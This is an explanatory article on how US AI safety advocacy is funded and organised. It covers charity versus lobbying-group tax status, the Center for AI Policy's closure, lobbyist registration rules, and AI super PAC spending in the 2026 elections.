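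The Survival and Flourishing Fund has been more willing to support lobbying groups. It advises funders, mainly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, on which grants to make. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, $516,000 for Encode and $383,000 for the Secure AI Project, which works on state AI bills. Together these made up about 5% of the $34.33 million recommended. An earlier round had recommended $1,621,000 for the Action Fund alone.

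It is less clear whether a 501(c)(4) could apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026. The fund expected to distribute $20–40 million in that year's round and asked nonprofit applicants to have charity status or a host with that status. Read literally, this requirement would exclude a 501(c)(4) without a charity host. But a more general page on the fund's site from March 2026 says it can recommend grants to any "registered non-profit/charity".

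Tristan Williams, who had worked at the Center for AI Policy, reviewed other funders' public grants in 2025. The Future of Life Institute rarely funded any 501(c)(4) other than its own, though Encode was a recent exception. Founders Pledge, which advises donors and runs funds, did not support 501(c)(4) work. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, did not seem to have funded any 501(c)(4)s.

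Williams also estimated what share of AI safety money pays for direct advocacy of the kind a 501(c)(4) does. Based on publicly listed grants, the share was less than 2%. Many grants are never made public, and the lists leave out individual donors, so Williams widened the estimate to 1–15%, with 90% confidence. Someone familiar with the field's funding suggested 2.5% as a best guess. If the field spends $800 million a year, 2.5% would be $20 million. But Williams put total spending anywhere from $400 million to $2 billion. Combining the low ends of both ranges gives $4 million a year, and combining the high ends gives $300 million.

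Williams's best guess for the whole field in a year is probably too low for 2026. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), said that year that it had raised $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic. That is four times Williams's guess, though some of the money may go to election work.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a 501(c)(4) that wanted Congress to pass binding AI safety laws. Four volunteers with no political experience launched it in June 2023. It made its first professional hires that winter, and much of the original team left soon afterwards. It reached its full size of ten people only in January 2025.

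Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, described its work in an appeal for donations in May 2025. By then CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices and 20 events. Its main product was a model bill, the Responsible AI Act, published in April 2024. The bill would have:

- required private audits of the most advanced AI systems, and created a government office that could block a system's release if the audit was inadequate;
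- made sellers of AI chips report large wholesale sales;
- let groups of people sue over AI disasters that caused at least $1 billion of damage;
- given the government emergency powers over AI systems that were escaping control or causing a catastrophe.

A revised version in April 2025 relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy, to appeal to Republicans.

CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills written by others, and three congressional offices accepted its edits to their drafts, although none of those three bills passed. It endorsed two candidates for Congress, which a charity could not have done. One of them, Representative Tom Kean Jr. of New Jersey, later wrote to the heads of AI companies with questions about their voluntary security commitments. Green-Lowe says the letter echoed language from CAIP's candidate survey.

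All this cost about $1.6 million a year, most of it for salaries. A charity of that size could have spent up to $230,000 on lobbying. Raising money had been easy in 2024, when several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. In 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half. By May it had about $150,000 left, roughly one month's costs.

Green-Lowe listed five remaining potential sources of money. The Future of Life Institute's grants were very competitive, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had said it would limit its grants to 501(c)(4)s. The Siegel Foundation had not yet agreed to accept an application. CAIP was also raising money for a single project on Manifund, a crowdfunding site. A private donor had pledged money to a new 501(c)(3) partner that CAIP was setting up, but IRS delays were holding up the gift. The appeal failed, and CAIP closed in 2025.

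### Why did the money stop?

Williams thinks CAIP's own mistakes mattered more than they first seemed. CAIP hired too quickly and put some people in jobs that did not suit them, which left it short of technical expertise. Staff disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. Thomas Larsen, a co-founder, left in the spring of 2024. According to Green-Lowe, Larsen had found political change harder than expected and preferred research and writing. Green-Lowe came to believe funders read far too much into Larsen's departure.

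Eight funders turned CAIP down, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. Green-Lowe reports that none had specific criticisms they could share. Some said other opportunities looked more promising, or that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer. Others had heard from third parties that CAIP was not a good use of money.

Williams and Green-Lowe think that funders also set too high a bar for advocacy in general. In his series of posts *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe blames this partly on the major funders' staff being mostly academic researchers, and partly on informal procedures for judging applications. Some extra caution is reasonable, though, because clumsy advocacy can do harm in a way that a weak research paper usually can't.

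Fear of bad publicity may have played a part. A government relations professional who commented on the Green-Lowe appeal said that press coverage, including in Politico, had tied AI safety advocates to their wealthy funders and made federal policy work riskier for them. The commenter did not know whether this had influenced any of CAIP's funders.

Legal limits on donors do not fully explain CAIP's closure, because funders who wanted to pay for lobbying could do so, and several chose other groups. Open Philanthropy had already found a way to fund ARI. Two of the eight funders that declined to support CAIP were individuals, Scott Alexander and JueYan Zhang, and no tax rule stops an individual from giving to a 501(c)(4). The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported CAIP before, recommended $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in the year CAIP closed.

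The lack of a partner charity probably hurt CAIP at the end. CAIP had published 14 research papers, a weekly newsletter and a podcast, and a charity could have done much of that work with foundation money. Starting the charity earlier might have avoided the wait for the IRS and would have eased the shortage, but it probably would not have replaced half of CAIP's income.

CAIP therefore seems to have closed mainly because of problems with its staff and reputation, and partly because few donors fund this kind of work. The evidence comes mostly from two former employees, and the funders have not given their side in detail.

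### Should donors move money from research to advocacy?

Green-Lowe's *An Activist View of AI Governance* estimates that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate and argues that the ratio should be reversed. On this view, the central problem is that AI companies profit from moving fast while the public bears much of the risk. Green-Lowe argues that researchers already understand this well enough to recommend audits and liability rules, but that the political effort to get them passed is missing.

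As evidence, Green-Lowe lists eleven "orphaned" policies that researchers have proposed but nobody has properly developed or promoted. One is a 2020 proposal that AI companies commit in advance to sharing extreme profits with the rest of humanity. Five years later, according to Green-Lowe, nobody had drafted a sample clause for a company's charter. Green-Lowe also points to the spring of 2023, when warnings from prominent AI figures alarmed Congress, but the AI safety movement had neither a concrete bill nor a political network ready.

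One objection to advocacy is that it can make AI safety a partisan issue, which half of Congress might then oppose by reflex. Green-Lowe accepts the risk but thinks that about four hours of training per person, bipartisan hiring, and co-sponsors from both parties would deal with most of it. That seems optimistic, because training can stop advocates from making careless comparisons to climate policy but has no effect on how opponents or the press present the issue. Williams makes the stronger reply that AI is becoming political anyway, so it would not stay neutral even if careful advocates stayed out.

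Advocates might also succeed in passing a bad law. Congress seldom repeals statutes, and a rule that depends on today's measures of computing power could soon be out of date. Williams suggests expiry dates or compulsory reviews, and CAIP's model bill included an office to update the technical thresholds. These measures would help if the details were wrong, but less so if the whole approach was mistaken.

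Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, raises a third concern, that a failed bill can weaken the case for later ones. When California's governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, lawmakers elsewhere could conclude that the case for it had been poor. Green-Lowe answers that companies will fight any serious bill whenever it appears. Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and OpenAI had a total of 299 federal lobbyists in 2024. Advocates learn to deal with that opposition mainly by practising.

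The case for some shift towards advocacy seems reasonable, since a policy that nobody drafts or promotes has little chance of passing, but neither the three-to-one ratio nor CAIP's record proves it. The ratio counts people and doesn't measure what one more researcher or advocate would achieve. CAIP's meetings and accepted edits show that it had access to Congress, but none of the bills it edited became law.

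This does not mean that the money should go to 501(c)(4)s in particular. A reader of *Stop donating to AI safety research* replied that charities which campaign on AI risk, such as Palisade Research and PauseAI, are also short of money, even though foundations can fund them freely. The reader attributed this to most big funders disliking advocacy about extinction risk, whatever the organisation's tax status. The post's author agreed that the line between research and advocacy matters more than tax status, but said the shortage is still worst at 501(c)(4)s because so many donors exclude them.

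Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations, Palisade was due to receive $1,133,000, more than any of the three lobbying groups. However, $928,000 of that depended on Palisade raising matching donations from other donors.

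## What does the split mean for researchers' careers and for credibility with policymakers?

Policy researchers at a charity can do most of their job, from publishing reports to teaching congressional staff how AI systems work, without lobbying. When the work does require lobbying, the charity has to count the time against its limit or leave the work to its 501(c)(4) affiliate, which also handles anything to do with elections.

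### One week, two employers

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, 28 for a charity and 12 for its affiliate.

| Day | Work | Hours | Employer | How it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Writes a balanced report on AI incidents | 8 | Charity | Research |
| Tuesday | Explains safety testing to Senate staff, then drafts a comment on an agency rule | 8 | Charity | Not lobbying under tax law |
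| Wednesday | Answers a committee's written request | 5 | Charity | Not lobbying |
| Wednesday | Tells a senator's aide why the charity supports a bill | 3 | Charity | Direct lobbying |
| Thursday | Asks Senate offices to vote for the bill | 8 | Affiliate | Direct lobbying |
| Friday | Edits a research paper | 4 | Charity | Research |
| Friday | Compares candidates' AI policies for an endorsement | 4 | Affiliate | Election work |

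Researchers can most easily lobby by accident when they brief legislative staff. If an aide asks what a researcher thinks of a pending bill, an answer in favour of it is direct lobbying, even though the aide raised the subject. The researcher can decline to answer, or answer and record the time as lobbying.

The Lobbying Disclosure Act's 20% test applies separately to the hours worked for each employer. Lobbying takes up 11% of this researcher's time at the charity but 67% of their time at the affiliate. If that continues for three months and the affiliate spends enough on lobbying to have to register, it must list the researcher as a lobbyist, even if they lobby only one day a week.

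A split job can also make a researcher ineligible for student loan forgiveness. Public Service Loan Forgiveness cancels the rest of a person's federal student loans after ten years of payments, if they worked at least 30 hours a week for qualifying employers during that time. Charities generally qualify, but a 501(c)(4) that lobbies on AI probably doesn't. This researcher works 28 hours a week at the charity, so they would fall two hours short. They would probably meet the requirement if the charity employed them full-time and billed the affiliate for the other 12 hours.

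Charity staff can donate to candidates and campaign for them in their own time, like anyone else. They can't use the charity's offices, email lists or paid hours for this, or endorse a candidate at its events. Directors need to be especially clear that they are speaking for themselves. Registered lobbyists must report their own federal political contributions twice a year.

Political donations are often easy to trace to an employer. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000 to a super PAC that supports AI regulation, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. A super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections independently of candidates, must name its donors. Citation Needed's *Public First*, part of an online tracker of political spending, groups donations by employer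 and lists $500,000 next to "University of California", which is presumably Cohen's donation and not the university's.

### What registering as a lobbyist can cost later

The legal effects of registration on a later government career are fairly limited, and many of them depend on who is president.

The Obama administration barred registered lobbyists from federal advisory committees. After several lobbyists sued, the Office of Management and Budget narrowed the ban in 2014. Under that guidance, a lobbyist can sit on a committee as the representative of an organisation or industry, but not as an independent expert. An AI researcher would be most likely to want an expert seat.

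**Jobs in the executive branch.** President Biden's 2021 ethics pledge barred lobbyists from joining an agency they had lobbied in the previous two years. It also barred them from working on the issues they had lobbied on, so someone who had lobbied on AI needed a waiver to work on it in the administration. President Trump revoked the pledge in January 2025 without replacing it. If the president who takes office in January 2029 restores a two-year rule, it could cover lobbying from January 2027 onwards.

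Another ethics rule would apply even to a researcher who has never lobbied. New officials generally have to stay out of matters in which an employer from the past year is a party, such as a grant to that employer.

Congress has no similar waiting period for lobbyists who join its staff, but the Senate bars aides who become lobbyists from lobbying their old office for a year after they leave. Fellowship programmes that place people in Congress or agencies set their own terms, so it is worth asking about them before registering as a lobbyist.

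The effect on reputation is harder to judge. An employer can take someone off its list of lobbyists when they stop lobbying, but the old filings remain public. A university might see those filings as a sign of bias, while a Senate office might see them as a sign of useful experience.

### Where the jobs are

In 2025, Green-Lowe counted about 203 full-time-equivalent researchers working on US AI governance and about 56 advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. He used job titles on public websites and LinkedIn, and left out technical safety researchers and government employees. He also left out the Center for AI Policy's own staff of ten, who were about to lose their jobs. Some researchers spend part of their time persuading officials, and Green-Lowe estimated that adjusting for this would still leave almost three researchers per advocate.

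The count is rough because one person sorted the job titles. It is also out of date, since it predates Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) whose fundraising has probably paid for many advocacy jobs. No newer count using the same method seems to exist.

Training was even more lopsided. Williams found more than ten fellowships for AI governance researchers in 2025 and none for advocates. Graduates can apply for a research fellowship that provides a salary and a mentor, but those who want to lobby have to find an employer willing to train them.

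Research jobs may also be more secure. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, the nonprofit, which studies trends in AI, received $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. That grant would have covered the Center for AI Policy's costs for about 14 years.

Sneha Revanur, Encode's founder, still recommends advocacy to people who suit it. In a May interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026), she called it one of the most under-resourced and talent-constrained ways to make AI go well. But she warned that it takes two opposite habits of mind, and that getting good at one tends to weaken the other.

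Politics rewards people who can build relationships and adjust a message to each audience. Someone who overdoes this can become expert at delivering a message without asking whether they believe it. AI safety circles reward careful analysis, even questioning offhand remarks as if they were important claims. Revanur credits this habit with making the community right about many things, but says it doesn't automatically change anything.

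A researcher with two employers has the difficult task of weighing the evidence in one job and pushing for a bill in the other. Timesheets separate the costs of the two jobs, but they can't stop commitments made while pushing for the bill from influencing the researcher's next report. A group with enough money could give the two jobs to different people.

### Does keeping research apart from lobbying win trust?

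Epoch AI goes further than the law requires by doing no lobbying and making no policy recommendations. It might estimate how many developers a proposed computing threshold would cover, and point out that a narrower rule would need a higher threshold, but it wouldn't say which threshold to choose. It has advised the UK government and the EU AI Office, so this restriction doesn't rule out influence.

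Epoch AI stays out of lobbying but has still faced questions about its independence. It has had contracts with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, and it invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. In January 2025 it acknowledged that it should have been more open about OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark. It now lists donations of $70,000 or more and most of its larger contracts, and says that when choosing partners it considers whether it will keep full editorial independence.

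Groups that lobby openly also get meetings. Encode has helped to pass state laws, and congressional offices accepted the Center for AI Policy's edits to their bills. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute said it had already met two dozen lawmakers while planning to expand into formal lobbying. A meeting doesn't show that the lawmaker trusted the research, though.

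No study seems to have directly tested whether legislative staff discount research from organisations with lobbying arms. But researchers at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, lost some access to legislators because of its separately incorporated lobbying affiliate, Heritage Action. In 2013 Heritage Action angered House Republicans by campaigning against a farm bill that many of them supported. The Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, responded by barring the foundation's staff from its weekly meetings. One case can't show how often this happens, and Heritage remained influential afterwards.

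Green-Lowe describes a different approach, in which groups worried about catastrophic AI risk present themselves as mainstream think tanks with broad interests. He thinks this fails because politicians who believe it have no particular reason to call the group in an AI emergency, and those who see through it have a reason not to trust the group. That may be too pessimistic, since a general think tank can first build a reputation on other subjects. But such groups do risk looking evasive, as Open Philanthropy found in 2023.

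### The Horizon fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, places technology specialists in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, and pays their salaries. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows in 2022. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, 2023) reported that the programme had fellows working on AI or biosecurity for senators who were shaping AI legislation. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay for such placements.

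Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. He called the arrangement a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from.

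Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, denied that financial interests motivated the organisation or its grantees, and said Open Philanthropy had played no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk. According to an August 2022 document found by Politico, the fellowship would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks, and it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview.

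Moving lobbying into a 501(c)(4) would have done nothing to answer Stretton's objection. The fellows worked inside government, and the think tanks in the article, such as RAND and the Center for a New American Security, were research organisations. The critics worried about who paid for the expertise and whether lawmakers knew.

One episode involving RAND came closer to lobbying. Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, emailed outside groups a detailed proposal for AI licensing and said about 40 congressional staffers had already seen it. He described it as "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet, which RAND said was because the proposal wasn't final. A disclaimer like "not a RAND report" may protect an institution's name, but a reader who learns of it later could easily trust the arrangement less than open lobbying.

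Since then, more of the field's influence has become visible because the Center for AI Safety's affiliate and Americans for Responsible Innovation now file public lobbying reports. There is still no agreement on who should pay for expert staff in Congress, though Zwetsloot said Congress should ideally have its own.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, was sitting down to dinner with his wife when a sheriff's deputy served him with a subpoena from OpenAI. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode. Encode had criticised OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional company and filed a brief supporting some of Elon Musk's arguments in his lawsuit against OpenAI. It was also promoting SB 53, the California AI safety bill.

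*A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI demanded all of Calvin's private communications about SB 53. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked him for every document related to its governance and investors. He said complying would have meant listing every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring.

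Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with OpenAI's commercial competitors. He cited Encode's support for Musk's side in the lawsuit and funding that it had not "fully disclosed", and called subpoenas a normal part of litigation. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great".

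Encode replied that Musk did not fund it, and it refused to hand over any documents. By October 2025, Calvin had heard nothing more from OpenAI, and Governor Newsom had signed SB 53. The dispute brought Encode more attention than it had ever had.

Kwon's explanation would have justified questions about Musk's money, but it doesn't easily explain a demand for Calvin's communications about a state bill. Even so, incomplete disclosure gave OpenAI a public reason for asking. A group that publishes all its funders can still get a subpoena, but its opponents will find it harder to suggest that a rival is secretly funding it. A court could also order researchers to produce their messages about a bill, whichever half of the organisation employs them.

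### Secret donors and the 2026 election

Neither 501(c)(4)s nor public charities have to name their donors publicly, although private foundations do. This secrecy matters more at a 501(c)(4) because it can give money to a super PAC. If someone gives $1 million to a 501(c)(4), which then gives $1 million to a super PAC, the super PAC's filings name only the 501(c)(4).

Public First Action, led by former representatives Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, uses this arrangement. It supports AI safeguards and has three linked super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First. It had raised $80 million by June 2026, about $60 million of it from donors other than Anthropic. Anthropic gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July (Anthropic, 2026).

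Neither of Anthropic's gifts can go towards influencing elections. Transformer reasoned that at least the $5.5 million Public First Action had passed to its super PACs by April must therefore have come from donors the group hadn't named. By the end of September, one of those super PACs, Jobs and Democracy, had received $15.4 million from Public First Action, about three-quarters of the super PAC's total funds raised, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

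Anthropic's restriction may matter less than it seems. If its $40 million pays for polling and public education, other donors' money can go to elections instead. Anthropic's staff have also given in their own names, providing $3.15 million of the $3.41 million that the Public First super PAC raised between April and June, according to Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026).

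Leading the Future, the rival network, wants light regulation and a single national standard for AI. It raises its election money mainly through a super PAC that names its donors. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. The network also funds a 501(c)(4), Build American AI, which need not name its other donors. Transformer considered Public First Action's secrecy more serious because Build American AI was not Leading the Future's main tool for influencing elections.

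In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, alleged in an FEC complaint that two super PACs in the Leading the Future network had sent more than 90% of their spending that year, over $10 million, to two Delaware corporations. The group argued that this concealed which companies were making the advertisements, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

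Public First Action's approach is common in Washington. The four main super PACs that work to elect Democrats and Republicans to Congress took $197.7 million from affiliated groups with secret donors between January 2025 and June 2026, according to Issue One's *Top super PACs raise nearly $200 million and counting from secret donors* (2026). But Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue, so it is easier to accuse of hypocrisy than a party committee would be.

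The election gave neither network a clear victory. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The largest contest was a June primary in New York. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, and Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

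Darline Graham lost South Carolina's Senate race in November despite $4.8 million in support from super PACs linked to Leading the Future, their biggest bet on a competitive race. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, had called her "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million left. Most Republicans backed by either AI super PAC network lost in the closest races, but Democrats won control of Congress that night, so AI may have had little to do with those losses.

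The spending could still affect how lawmakers receive AI research. Defending Our Values, part of a network Carson leads, spent $857,426 supporting Scott Singer, who lost to Representative Jared Moskowitz of Florida. Carson co-founded both Public First Action and Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose partner charity is the Center for Responsible Innovation. If a researcher from that charity asks to brief Moskowitz's office, the staff may remember that Carson's network tried to unseat their boss, even though the law bars the charity from taking part in elections.
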